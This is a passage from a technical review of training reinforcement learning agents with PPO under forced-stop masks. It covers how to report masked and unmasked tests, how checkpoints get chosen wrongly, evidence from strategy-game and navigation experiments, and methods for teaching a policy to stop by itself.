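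Wei and colleagues keep such figures out of their rankings and use them only for diagnosis. They note that the calculation leaves out episodes in which the model stopped before finishing the task, because nobody knows whether it would have finished. A forced-stop mask has the same limit, since it doesn't prevent the agent from stopping too early. Depending on the model, between 30% and 55% of failed episodes ended when the model stopped with the task unfinished, so an oracle that also blocked early stops might help much more.

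### What to report

The clearest way to present an experiment with forced stops is to train agents with and without the mask, and test each of them both ways. Suppose plain PPO produces an agent that reaches solutions in 30% of episodes and stops there with probability 0.9, while training with the mask produces the agent from the earlier example, with a reach rate of 0.9 and a stop rate of 0.05. If a missed stop leads back to a solution half the time for both, the results are:

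| | Forced test | Free test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the mask | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Trained with the mask | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Testing each agent under its own training conditions shows a rise from 0.28 to 0.90, while testing both without the mask shows a fall from 0.28 to 0.09. A paper that ran only one of these comparisons could correctly report either result. They differ because, as the full table shows, training with the mask made the agent three times as good at finding solutions but much worse at stopping there.

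The lilGym experiments fill only the right-hand column because all their tests were without the mask. Tests with the mask might have shown why training with it lowered scores on TOWER-FLIPIT. If the reach rate had held steady, the drop in scores would have come from errors in stopping.

The stop rate should be reported separately, and counting stops is a poor way to measure it. At a stop rate of 0.001, 1,000 visits to solution states would produce about one stop. A better measure is the probability the network assigns to stop, averaged over the first solution state in each episode. Including later visits biases the average downward, because an agent returns only to states where it failed to stop. Suppose it always stops in half of the solution states and never in the other half. The average over first visits is 0.5, but if each miss leads back to the same state half the time, the average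 over all visits is 0.33.

A high stop rate means little without the rate of *false stops*, the share of episodes in which the agent stops outside a solution state, because an agent that stops in every state has a perfect stop rate but completes no tasks. False stops also lower the reach rate in both kinds of test. If the agent has a 1% chance of stopping in each unfinished state and must pass through 20 of them, false stops end about 18% of its episodes before it reaches a solution.

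Reducing false stops can make an agent too reluctant to stop. Wei and colleagues had one model reflect on the images from before and after each action. The share of episodes that ended in a false stop fell by 13.0 percentage points, but the share that ran out of steps rose by 8.8, so the success rate rose by only about 4.

A test can also draw actions at random from the policy's probabilities, as in PPO training, or take the most probable action every time (*greedy* choice). With 1,000 actions, the two can give very different results. Suppose that in a solution state, stop has a probability of 0.05 and the 999 building actions share the rest equally, at just under 0.001 each. A sampling agent stops on average once in 20 visits to that state, while a greedy agent stops every time. Now suppose stop has a probability of 0.4 and one building action has 0.5. A sampling agent stops on average on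 two visits in five, and a greedy agent never does. If the greedy agent returns to the same solution state, it will make the same choice again unless it has some memory of the earlier visit.

The default way of choosing actions differs even between closely related libraries. The `evaluate_policy` function in Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* picks them greedily, while the `predict` function in SB3-Contrib's masked version of PPO samples them.

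Each result also needs several training runs with different random seeds, and the paper should report each run separately. Suppose three runs all end with a reach rate of 0.9 but have stop rates of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.6. The forced score is 0.90 each time, so training looks stable, but the free scores are 0.002, 0.086 and 0.675. Their average, 0.25, isn't close to any of them. Such a spread is plausible when forced stops don't train the stop action, because its probability then depends on what happens in other states.

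The number of test episodes matters too. Batra and colleagues describe an agent that follows nearly the same route every time but stops sometimes just inside the success zone and sometimes just outside it, so they needed many episodes to get a reliable average score. If an agent's true free score is 0.086, a test of 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.03, which is too large to distinguish it reliably from an agent that scores 0.05.

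### How the wrong checkpoint gets chosen

Training programs usually save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best score. The mask can lead them to keep the wrong one. Suppose the agent becomes steadily better at finding solutions while its stop rate falls, as it can when the push to avoid stopping in unfinished states carries over to finished ones:

| Checkpoint | Reach rate | Stop rate | Forced score | Free score |
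|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Late | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The score with forced stops rises throughout, so choosing a checkpoint by that score picks the last one, which is the worst of the three without the mask. The usual advice about training curves makes this mistake easier to miss. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* describes the training curve as a good proxy that underestimates the agent's true performance, since most algorithms add random exploration during training. With forced stops, the curve can overestimate true performance by a factor of ten or more.

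Automatic tools can repeat the error. Stable-Baselines3's *Callbacks* documents a tool that tests the agent at intervals and saves the network with the highest average reward. The documentation tells users to wrap the test environment the same way as the training environment. If a wrapper forces the stop by replacing the agent's action, anyone who follows this advice will test with forcing on and select checkpoints by those results. Another tool ends training after several tests without a new best score. With the mask on, it could end training once the reach rate levels off, even if the stop rate is still rising.

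By default, the tool runs only five episodes per test. An agent with a free score of 0.086 would fail all five episodes 64% of the time, so choosing a checkpoint reliably from free tests requires far more episodes. The final score should come from new episodes, because the best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

SB3-Contrib makes it easy to leave the type of test unstated. Its masked version of PPO applies masks in training by default. When the trained agent chooses an action, the mask is an optional argument that defaults to none, and a comment in the sample code describes the use of masks as "manual and optional outside of learning". The test is therefore free unless the user passes in the mask, which makes it forced. SB3-Contrib also warns that users must use its mask-aware evaluation tools to evaluate a masked model properly. This is good advice for masks that exclude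 illegal moves, because the rules still apply when the agent is in use. With a forced-stop mask, following it produces a forced test, whether or not the reward check will exist outside training.

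## Experiments on removing masks and on deciding when to stop

All the lilGym tests ran without the mask, so they can't show how much worse an agent performs once the forced stops end. No other published experiment seems to measure this for PPO. The closest evidence comes from agents that trained with a mask blocking invalid actions and then had to act without it, and from navigation agents that had to decide when they had arrived, though no program had ever forced them to stop.

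### Taking the mask away in a strategy game

In 2020, Huang and Ontañón trained an agent with PPO on µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent controlled a base and a worker, and earned one point when the worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to the base. Episodes lasted up to 200 steps, and each training run lasted 500,000 steps.

An action in µRTS has eight parts, including the square of the unit that should act, what that unit should do, and the square it should attack. By the paper's count, there are about 2.4 million combinations on a 4 by 4 map and 3.1 billion on a 24 by 24 map. The network chooses each part separately, which shrinks the problem, but it still has to pick a square with a unit it can command. Usually only two squares qualify, so a random pick is valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% of the time on the largest. The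 mask restricted only the acting unit and the attack target to valid squares, so some invalid actions remained possible.

Huang and Ontañón compared four regimes on four map sizes, with four runs each:

- *Penalty*: there is no mask, and an invalid action costs 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point.
- *Masking*: the mask applies both when the agent acts and when PPO updates the policy.
- *Naive masking*: the mask applies when the agent acts, but the update uses the unmasked probabilities.
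- *Mask removed*: the agent trains as under masking, then acts without the mask.

The table gives the average return over the last ten episodes, with the best of the four penalty settings for each map.

| Map | Masking | Mask removed | Best penalty setting | Naive masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 40.0 | 59.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 0.5 | 40.0 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 1.0 | 40.0 |
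| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 0.5 | 38.5 |

Removing the mask reduced the agent's return by 16% on the smallest map, 35% on the next and 57% on the two largest. On the three larger maps, it still scored at least 17 times as much as any agent trained with penalties.

Exploration explains much of that lead. With the mask, agents found their first reward after 250 to 400 steps on every map. With penalties, they needed between 2,000 and about 17,000. But on the 16 by 16 map, the agents trained with penalties found their first reward after about 2,000 steps, very early in training, and still finished with a return of 1 or less. On the 10 by 10 map, a penalty of 1 point produced agents that never selected an invalid unit but also never harvested anything. They had learned only to avoid the penalty, like the molecule agent that stopped before its first reaction.

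The agents trained with the mask had learned to harvest, and in this game they could still do so despite making many mistakes once the mask was removed. On the largest map, about 150 of their 200 actions per episode selected a square with no unit on it. The game discards such actions, so the worker loses a step but can act correctly on the next one. On the smallest map, where exploration is easy enough without a mask, these agents lost their lead. They scored 33.5 without the mask, while agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 scored 40.

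### Why part of the skill survived

The mask in µRTS usually left two units to choose from, and this probably matters a great deal. When a masked update shifts probability from the base to the worker, it raises the worker's logit and lowers the base's, but doesn't directly change the logits of the excluded squares. The worker therefore also becomes more likely relative to the excluded squares.

Suppose that all logits start out equal and the masked policy learns to pick the worker 99% of the time. The worker's logit is then about 2.3 above its starting value and the base's about 2.3 below. Without the mask, and ignoring any effect of shared weights, the policy would pick the worker with a probability of

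$$\frac{e^{2.3}}{e^{2.3} + e^{-2.3} + 14} \approx 0.41 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{e^{2.3}}{e^{2.3} + e^{-2.3} + 574} \approx 0.017$$

on the smallest and the largest map. This matches the direction of the results, since the loss grew with the size of the map. The real agents did better than the calculation on the largest map, where about a quarter of their actions selected a valid unit. Some of them may have been more than 99% sure of the worker, and what the network learned with the worker on one square may have helped it on others.

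A forced-stop mask leaves only one action available. That action gets no gradient when the ratio is computed with the mask, so the forced steps can't make stopping more likely relative to other actions. The partial success in µRTS is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep stopping once the mask is removed. A missed stop can also do more harm than an invalid command, because the agent takes a legal building action instead and changes the finished work.

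Naive masking is closer to what forced-stop training requires. Its update acts on the unmasked probabilities. The unmasked and mixed ratios both do this, and the paper's description fits either one. Naive masking scored as well as ordinary masking on the two middle maps and better on the smallest, where the agent learned to cross the map for extra resources. But on the largest map it took 49% of the training run to reach the target score, compared with 18% for ordinary masking. The policy also changed far more between updates than in any other regime, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

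Huang and Ontañón removed the mask only from agents that had trained with masked updates. Removing it from the naively masked agents would have been more useful here, because it could have shown whether updating on the unmasked probabilities prepares an agent to act without the mask.

### A near-total collapse in newer tests

Zabounidis and colleagues got a much worse result in 2026 when they trained PPO agents with true masks in Craftax and in a MiniHack corridor, then tested them without those masks. The scores below are for the largest of their three networks, averaged over four runs of 10,240 test episodes each.

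| Task | Trained and tested with the true mask | Same agent without the true mask | Trained and tested with no mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax | 45.6 | −0.9 | 43.9 |
| Craftax-Classic | 18.9 | −0.9 | 19.2 |
| MiniHack corridor | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

In µRTS, agents whose mask was removed still beat agents that never had one on all but the smallest map. In Craftax, they did far worse than agents that never had one. Craftax has only 43 actions, so an agent without a mask eventually learns the task, even though some vital actions are suppressed early on. When training without a mask works, training with one that is later removed helps only if it produces a better policy, which it didn't in these tests.

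The drop may overstate the effect of removing the mask. In the tests without true masks, a classifier's predictions took their place, but these agents had never trained such a classifier. If the program used an untrained one, it would have blocked many valid actions too, which is harsher than simply lifting the mask. In Craftax, all three networks fell to −0.9, although their scores with the true mask ranged from 30.4 to 45.6. That looks more like agents that could hardly act than agents that occasionally chose a wrong action.

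Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the drop in score after masks are removed to the overlapping internal features described earlier. Agents that had also learned to predict which actions were valid kept most of their score. The same remedy applies to stopping.

Descending a staircase in Craftax resembles stopping, because both actions are vital but useful in only a few states. The Craftax mask removes "descend" wherever there is no staircase, so the agent never learns that descending fails there. At a staircase, it chooses freely and learns from the result. The forced-stop mask, by contrast, lets the agent choose freely in unfinished states and forces it to stop in solution states. One would therefore expect a Craftax agent without its mask to try to descend where there is no staircase, and a forced-stop agent without its mask to fail to stop at solutions.

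### Two warnings from related work

Things other than the mask can also change between training and testing. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski et al., 2024) studies PPO with continuous actions, such as a velocity in the plane. In one task, the agent has to reach a goal with a round obstacle on the direct path to it. The allowed actions are those that can't cause a collision, on average about 70% of all possible actions.

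One method Stolz and colleagues tested replaced every disallowed action with a random allowed one. Agents trained this way often reached the goal during training. In deployment they averaged a return of −60, not much better than the −71 of PPO without any aid and far below the 19 of the best masking method. None of the ten runs displayed in the paper reached the goal. The researchers attribute the difference to the agent sampling its actions from the policy in training but acting deterministically in deployment. Perhaps the random variation had helped it get around the obstacle. On two tasks with simulated quadrotors, the same method did about as well in deployment as the masks, so the problem depends on the task.

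If a researcher removes a forced-stop mask and switches from sampled to greedy actions in the same test, either change could lower the score, so the effect of greedy actions could easily be mistaken for the effect of removing the mask.

A mask can also do harm while it is still in use. In *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD*, Casey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add geometric constraints to engineering sketches, such as making two lines parallel or fixing the radius of a circle. The aim is to determine the position of every part without contradictions, and a commercial solver checks the result. Their best reinforcement learning method fully constrained 93% of sketches, compared with 34% for the supervised model it started from.

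Casey and colleagues found that blocking certain invalid actions made learning worse with every reinforcement learning algorithm they tried. They suggest that the model lost useful negative feedback and explored too little. They give no figures for this experiment, so the size of the decline is unknown. The model's starting point may also have mattered. It could already solve a third of the sketches, so it did not need the long search for a first reward that a mask could shorten in µRTS.

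A forced-stop mask also withholds negative feedback, and it could conceivably slow down an agent that already stops well. The sketch experiments didn't test that, and they didn't include a model whose mask was later removed. In one attempt with PPO, the solver's reward came only at the end of each sequence, successes were rare, and training collapsed. Forced stops can help most in that situation.

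### Arriving at the goal without stopping

Navigation experiments give cleaner evidence about the stop decision itself. *STOPWATCH* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that must find a named kind of object, such as a towel, in a building they have never seen, and stop next to it. The policy is a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text. It learned by imitating an expert program that explores each building systematically until it finds the object.

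When the goal was a kind of object that hadn't been a goal in training, the agent came within 0.25 metres of one in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. In 24% of episodes, it got that close but still failed, typically by walking on. Liu and colleagues then gave the same policy a short, correct text before every action, listing the kinds of objects in view and the distance to the goal. Success rose to 89%, and failures after arrival fell to 5%.

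Only part of that gain comes from fixing missed stops. The share of episodes in which the agent never got close also fell, from 24% to 6%. Some of those episodes had ended early because the agent stopped in the wrong place, which it never did with the extra text. The agent may also have used the distance to steer. Forcing a stop on arrival, with everything else unchanged, would have raised success to about 76%, so forcing could have gained at most about 24 of the 37 points in a test.

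Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of examples. Every step of a demonstration teaches the policy how to search, and searching is much the same for any object. Each demonstration contains only one stop, always for an object on the training list. An episode that ends in a forced stop also has many building actions and a single stop.

Imitating an expert's stop gives the network the same kind of gradient as a forced stop with the unmasked ratio, but its weight doesn't shrink as a value estimate rises. This policy therefore had, in effect, the strongest form of that training signal, yet it still failed after about a third of its arrivals at new kinds of objects. A forced-stop agent trained with the unmasked ratio could well stop reliably on familiar solutions and miss unfamiliar ones, so its test set should include both.

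An agent that recognises the goal more often can still succeed less often if it also detects goals that aren't there. In a further experiment, a separate model described the scene and the policy received the correct distance. With a model trained for the task, the goal was detected in 78% of the images where it was visible, and the agent succeeded in 78.6% of episodes. With GPT-6 Luna, which had no such training, detection rose to 90% but success fell to 72.9%. Luna also listed more objects that weren't in the annotations, and these false detections lead to false stops.

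The same study found serious errors in the benchmark's reward check. An agent looking for a couch got no credit for stopping at one if it was labeled a sofa. Other objects had the wrong label or none. After a manual audit, Liu and colleagues dropped 23% of the episodes with new kinds of objects and merged 2,408 labels into 540 classes. The expert program's success rate was 72% under the official rule and 96% under the corrected one. During training, a forced-stop mask built on the original labels would not have stopped an agent at a couch labeled as a sofa, and an agent that chose to stop there would have been trained not to.

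### Stopping before arrival

The experiment mentioned earlier, in which an oracle decides when to stop, comes from Karim and colleagues' *AlphaNav*. The agent follows written directions through a building and succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. In training, it first imitated reference routes. It then navigated part of the way itself, and the training program labelled the states it reached with the correct direction and whether it should stop. The test covered 1,839 episodes in 11 unfamiliar buildings.

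The oracle stopped the agent as soon as it was within 1.5 metres of the goal and never anywhere else. Karim and colleagues tested one training run this way and also replaced the agent's choice of route with a perfect one, which gives four combinations:

| | Agent decides when to stop | Perfect stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses the route | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| Perfect route | 84.6% | 99.7% |

A perfect stop adds 19 points with the agent's own route and 15 with a perfect route. A perfect route adds more, 31 points with the agent's own stop and 27 with a perfect stop. Each improvement helps by a similar amount with or without the other, which is good evidence that reaching the goal and stopping there are largely separate skills in this task.

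A forced stop would not fix most of the stopping errors, however. Averaged over three training runs, 34.0% of episodes ended with a stop although the agent had made no decision within 3 metres of the goal. The agent passed within 3 metres and still failed in only 8.9% of episodes. The oracle helps with both kinds of error, but a forced-stop mask would not prevent the early stops. The share of episodes in which the agent came close enough at some point, 62.2% in the run with the oracle, indicates the mask's likely effect in a test.

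| Task | Agent decides when to stop | Forced stop on arrival (estimate) | With more help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding new kinds of objects | 52% | 76% | 89% with correct information about the goal |
| Following written directions | 53.6% | 62.2% | 72.5% with a perfect stop |

In the first task, most of the gain from the help comes from correcting missed stops. In the second, about half comes from preventing early stops. A single figure for "perfect stopping" would hide this difference.

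The early stops in the second task are hard to remove by adjusting the stopping threshold. The agent stops when its estimated probability of being at the goal exceeds 0.9. Karim and colleagues calculated that success would have stayed between 51.6% and 53.3% at lower thresholds, down to 0.6. Given one decision near the goal and one far from it, the estimate is higher for the near one 89% of the time. However, an episode contains about 26 decisions on average, most of them far from the goal, and a single false stop ends it. Among the decisions that triggered a stop, the average estimate was 95.5%, but only 45.4% were made within the 2 metres that counted as "at the goal" in training.

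A training recipe that concentrated on the stop decision halved the error in the estimated probabilities, but success stayed about the same at 53.2%, and the agent stopped more than 5 metres from the goal as often as before. The probabilities improved on average, but this didn't reduce the confident mistakes that end episodes.

One smaller test removed images that the agent had during training, when it normally saw eight earlier images along with the current one. On 300 episodes in familiar buildings, success fell from 62.7% to 18.0% when it kept only four of the earlier images. With none, it never stopped at all, so it plainly couldn't decide to stop from the current view alone. The mechanism differs from removing a forced-stop mask, because the images are part of the network's input and the mask never is.

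Deciding when to stop is an old difficulty. The 2019 navigation agent described earlier lost more than half of its success when it had to end episodes itself, and Liu and colleagues cite papers from 2022 and 2023 that treat stopping as a separate problem.

None of these agents trained with forced stops, and neither of the 2026 policies learned with PPO. Large gaps between arriving and succeeding therefore arise without forcing. If a forced-stop agent reaches solutions in 76% of episodes and succeeds in 52%, that alone is no evidence that the mask caused the gap, because an agent trained without the mask might show the same one.

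### An experiment that could isolate forcing

Testing whether forcing causes missed stops requires varying only the forcing. Comparing two agents trained from scratch doesn't quite do this, because the agent with forced stops collects far more rewards, reaches different solutions and may be much further along in its training. Any of these differences could change its stop rate.

A better starting point is a single network that has learned to stop without forcing, say with a reach rate of 0.3 and a stop rate of 0.9. The researcher trains several copies of it further with PPO, using the same number of steps, rewards and way of choosing actions for each. The copies differ only in what happens in solution states. The predictions in the table follow from the equations in earlier sections, and nobody has tested them.

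| In solution states | Expected reach rate | Expected stop rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses | rises | holds or rises |
| Forced stop, masked ratio | rises | drifts, probably downwards |
| Forced stop, unmasked ratio | rises | holds or rises, at least until the advantage fades |
| The environment ends the episode | rises | same as with the masked ratio |

If the stop rate falls in the second and fourth rows but holds in the other two, the cause is probably that the policy gets no training signal about stopping. If it also falls in the third row, the fading advantage may be a cause. If it falls in all four rows, including for the copy that always chose its own actions, forcing isn't the cause.

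The stop rate should be measured on the same fixed set of solution states for every copy. Otherwise a copy could look better only because it had drifted towards solutions that are easy to recognise. A separate program could build the set from known answers to familiar and new tasks. It should add unfinished states that are one change away from a solution, so that an agent that stops in every state doesn't pass for a good one. Each copy also needs one test with the stop action forced and one without, as in the reporting scheme above.

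The comparison doesn't need many runs. If stop rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten runs per condition give the difference between two conditions a standard error of about 0.045, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would be easy to detect.

A second round should start from untrained networks, because forced stops are supposed to help untrained agents. This round has to make the comparison twice, after equal numbers of training steps and after equal numbers of rewarded episodes. The first comparison shows whether forcing is worth using, and the second shows whether an agent learns as much about stopping from a reward after a forced stop as from a reward after a stop it chose.

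lilGym would be a convenient place for both rounds, since it already has the reward checks and an option for forcing. The obvious task to begin with is TOWER-FLIPIT, where forcing lowered the scores for reasons that are still unknown.

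## Training a policy that stops without the mask

If the reward check will still be available when the agent is in use, the program can keep the mask on. Otherwise the policy, or something attached to it, has to learn when to stop. Forced stops can hinder this learning. They may give the stop action no gradient, or one that fades as the value estimate rises, and they leave the network with no experience of what follows a missed stop. Several remedies exist, but nearly all measurements of them come from agents that never trained with forced stops.

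### Fading the forcing out

One remedy is the partial forcing described earlier, with the forcing probability $f$ falling to zero during training. In a solution state, the agent stops with a total probability of $f + (1-f)q$ and takes each building action $a$ with probability $(1-f)\,\pi(a \mid s)$. These probabilities belong in the denominator of PPO's ratio:

$$\rho_{\text{stop}} = \frac{q}{f + (1-f)\,q_{\text{old}}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{build}} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{(1-f)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

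With $f = 0.5$ and $q_{\text{old}} = 0.001$, the total probability of a stop is 0.5005. At the first update, a stop has a ratio of about 0.002 and a building action has a ratio of 2. Stops are about 500 times as common as the policy alone would make them, and the ratio cancels this out. Before clipping, the average push on the stop logit is

$$q(1-q)\,(A_{\text{stop}} - A_{\text{build}}) \approx 0.001$$

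per visit if a missed stop leads nowhere. That is no stronger than without forcing, although it is much steadier. Unlike the push under permanent forcing, it doesn't fade as the value network learns. The value estimate settles at about 0.5, so a stop has an advantage of about 0.5 and a building action about −0.5, and the gap between them stays at 1.

The unmasked ratio, which ignores the forcing, gives an average push of about 0.25 in the same situation. It is biased toward stopping, but stopping is the right choice if all solutions earn the same reward.

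Clipping interferes with the correct ratio. A building action's ratio starts at $1/(1-f)$, which is above the clipping limit of 1.2 when $f$ is above about 0.17. A building action with a positive advantage then gives no gradient, while one with a negative advantage still does. The agent can therefore learn from building actions that turned out badly but not from those that turned out well, which matters if a larger reward lies a few steps further on.

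Lowering $f$ also corrects the preference for solutions that the network can't recognise. In the earlier example of two ways of building, with one chance to stop per attempt, once $f$ falls below about 0.8, training favours the way that produces solutions the network usually recognises.

The last phase of training must run with $f = 0$, because even a little forcing can hide the fact that a policy never stops on its own. Suppose an agent reaches a solution in 90% of episodes and then keeps damaging and repairing it, visiting solution states 20 times in each of those episodes. With $f = 0.1$, the program forces a stop at a solution in 88% of them, so the agent succeeds in 79% of all training episodes even though it would never succeed in a test without forcing.

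If the final phase starts too early, the rewards nearly vanish. It is probably safer to tie $f$ to the measured stop rate than to a fixed timetable, for instance by lowering it only once the stop rate passes 50%. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes *PIES*, a method that fades out a different training aid by shrinking the weight of an extra reward to zero, so the agent finishes its training on the original task.

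### Using the reward check as a label

With forced stops, the reward check already sorts every training state into solved and unfinished. The program can use these labels to train the stop action as a classifier and leave PPO to learn the building. Let $y$ be 1 in a solution state and 0 elsewhere. The loss is

$$L_{\text{stop}} = -w\,y \log q \;-\; (1-y)\log(1-q)$$

where $q$ here is the probability of stopping in whichever state the agent is in, and $w$ sets how much the rare solution states count. The program adds a multiple of this to PPO's own loss. A solution state pushes the stop logit up by $w(1-q)$, and an unfinished state pushes it down by $q$. With $w = 1$, the upward push starts at 0.999 and doesn't depend on the value estimate, so it shrinks only as the policy learns to stop.

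The loss has to include unfinished states. Suppose each episode passes through 20 unfinished states and one solution state, and the network can't yet tell them apart. If the program trained only on solution states, the stop probability would climb towards 1 everywhere, and the agent would stop at its first step. If it trained on all 21 states, the stop probability would settle at 1 in 21, or about 5%. Giving the solution state a weight of $w = 20$ would give both kinds of state equal influence, but it would raise the stop probability to 50% everywhere. The agent would then get through all 20 unfinished states without stopping only about once in a million episodes.

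More generally, a well-fitted classifier's odds are $w$ times the true odds. At $w = 50$, an output of 95% means a 28% chance that the state is solved. Anyone who uses such weights should choose the stopping threshold on fresh episodes, with solved and unsolved states in their natural proportions.

Near misses are the most useful negative examples, and the program can generate them if the simulator can save and restore states. It takes a random building action from a solution state, runs the check on the new state, and adds that state to the classifier's training data with its label. This requires one extra check per example. It also gives the classifier the states that follow a missed stop, which never appear in the data if the stop is always forced.

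### Separate classifiers for stopping

The same labels can train a separate classifier that ends the episode, so that the policy needs no stop action. In 2019, Wu and colleagues reported that a separate classifier worked much better than an extra stop action for finding rooms in a house, but they gave no figures. They used the classifier that already recognised room types for their agent, and it registered a room only after its confidence had stayed at 0.9 or more for three steps. Even with this design, success fell sharply when the agent had to end episodes itself, as described earlier.

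*Learning to Terminate in Object Navigation* (Song, Nguyen and Lee, 2023) trains a *judge model* alongside a policy gradient agent that looks for household objects. The agent has six actions, including Done. The judge sees the image and the target's position and size in it. A step is labelled positive if it earned at least 4 points, which only a correct Done does. In a task with thousands of actions, positive labels would be as rare as rewarded stops unless the program forced stops or checked in every state whether stopping would be rewarded.

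Most labels are negative even with six actions, so Song and colleagues used a *focal loss*, which gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right. It multiplies each example's loss by $(1-p)^{0.7}$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label. An example keeps 20% of its weight at $p = 0.9$ and 93% at $p = 0.1$.

In testing, the agent stops if the judge's and the policy's probabilities of stopping add up to at least 1.5. Otherwise, a random draw from the judge's probabilities determines whether the policy can choose Done. If the policy's probability of stopping were 0.001, the sum could never reach 1.5, and the judge could only block stops. This design is therefore better suited to preventing early stops than to correcting missed ones.

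Success rose from 65.3% to 71.4% overall, and from 50.0% to 57.9% when the shortest route took at least five steps. It rose from 50.0% to 75.6% in living rooms but fell from 82.4% to 63.2% in bathrooms. Song and colleagues also changed how the agent represents several objects of the same type, so the judge may not account for the whole gain. Their agent took longer to train than any other they tested.

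*SEES* (2026), a system that trains simulated kitchen robots with PPO, comes closer to the forced-stop setting. During training, a success function written by a language model ends the episode, so the robot never chooses to stop. The function's outputs are also the labels for a *termination head*, an extra output of the network that predicts whether the current subtask is complete. The head's classification loss is added to the PPO loss with a weight of 0.05. When the robot carries out a long task, the head replaces the success function and ends a subtask once the predicted probability of completion has been at least 0.95 for three steps in a row.

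The generated success functions agreed with the benchmark's own on 95.9% of the 900 episodes checked. The head wrongly signaled success in 3.3% of 243 subtask attempts, and its timing was off by 10.8 steps on average. A general vision-language model had a false success rate of 17.7% and a timing error of 112.6 steps on the same attempts.

The simulator controlled the robot in that test, so the results don't show how much the head's mistakes would reduce success. Some evidence comes from long tasks that the robots attempted before any PPO training. When the researchers split these tasks into subtasks and let the head end each one, success on familiar tasks fell from 10.2% to 9.5% with one base model and from 20.4% to 17.6% with another. They suggest that the separate instructions and the added stopping decisions may both have contributed to the drop.

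Waiting for three confirmations suits a robot whose completed work stays intact, but not an agent that must take a building action at every step, because that agent's next action may spoil the solution.

Supervision can also train a stopping rule without sampling any stops. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, trained a small network to decide when a language model has reasoned enough to act. They recorded the model's full reasoning and, at intervals of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), which action it would choose if it stopped there. The label $y_t$ is 1 if that action matches the one chosen after full reasoning. If $p_t$ is the probability of stopping at checkpoint $t$, the expected return is

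$$J = \sum_t \gamma^t\, y_t\; p_t \prod_{j<t}(1-p_j)$$

Waiting only reveals the next piece of the recorded text, so the program can calculate this sum exactly and differentiate it. The program forces a stop at the last checkpoint in both training and use, so this forced stop causes no mismatch between the two. The discount $\gamma$ penalizes waiting. At $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting ten more checkpoints is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a match by at least 10.6%, for example from 0.80 to 0.885.

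On a simulated shopping site, one model completed 42.8% of tasks with this rule, compared with 43.0% with full reasoning, and the rule reduced reasoning tokens by 42%. Oh and Lee collected about 444,000 labelled checkpoints for this model and site, each with its own generated action, and trained on a filtered subset. They warn that the training examples came from successful episodes and may not cover the situations that early stopping leads to.

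A building agent could use the same objective, since the reward check can label every state in a recorded episode. But when the stop probability in a solution state is 0.001, the objective's gradient with respect to the stop logit is about 0.001, roughly a thousandth of the classification loss's gradient. The classification loss is therefore better for starting training, and the exact objective could then fine-tune the balance between early and late stops.

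### Replacing the mask with a prediction

A network can also learn to predict the mask, so the program can still apply one at test time. Zabounidis and colleagues did this for masks that block invalid actions. They trained with the true mask and added one small classifier per action to the network's shared layers. At test time, the program blocked every action whose predicted chance of being valid was 0.5 or less. Training these classifiers also lowered the feature correlation described earlier from about 0.8 to 0.4.

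A mistake about an action that the policy would never choose has no effect, so the researchers weighted each error by how much it would change the policy's probabilities. The table gives the average scores in Craftax.

| Network | True mask at test | Predicted mask at test | Trained and tested with no mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 28.7 | 28.6 | 26.9 |
| Recurrent | 38.1 | 36.4 | 36.7 |
| Largest | 48.8 | 43.2 | 43.9 |

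With the predicted mask, the agents scored about as well as agents that had never had a mask. A plain focal loss was much less effective, with a score of 21.2 for the largest network. These results depend on correct labels in training, and the researchers expect noisy labels to make the predictions worse. The approach may be more useful in tasks where training without a mask fails altogether, as plain PPO did on one of the lilGym tasks.

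To replace a forced-stop mask, the network would have to predict only whether the current state is solved. Its errors would be more serious than in Craftax, where wrongly blocking one action still leaves others to choose from, because wrongly predicting a solution ends the episode. If an episode passes through 20 unfinished states, the classifier needs 99.9% accuracy on those states to limit wrong endings to 2% of episodes. If it misses a solution, the policy must decide whether to stop, so the policy's own stop action is worth training as well.

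A hand-written rule can replace a learned prediction. The robot in *Learning Category-level Last-meter Navigation from RGB Demonstrations of a Single-instance* learns by imitation to position itself next to a chair. Its policy often failed to stop even in a good position. The researchers attribute this to the demonstrations, which ended in slightly different positions because the robot can't make very fine movements. Their program compares the chair's outline in the current image with its outline in a goal image. It stops the robot if the outlines have an intersection over union above 0.6 and their centres are less than 25 pixels apart horizontally.

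With this rule, the robot reached the right position and faced the chair in 89% of trials with unfamiliar chairs. The success rate was 75% when it also had to match an exact orientation. The rule needs no extra training, and the same thresholds worked for suitcases and, less well, for drawer organisers. But it relies on a good outline of the object. Every attempt failed in one dimly lit scene, and incorrect or unstable outlines accounted for more than half of the indoor failures. The rule also needs a picture of the goal, so it couldn't help with a new ARC puzzle.

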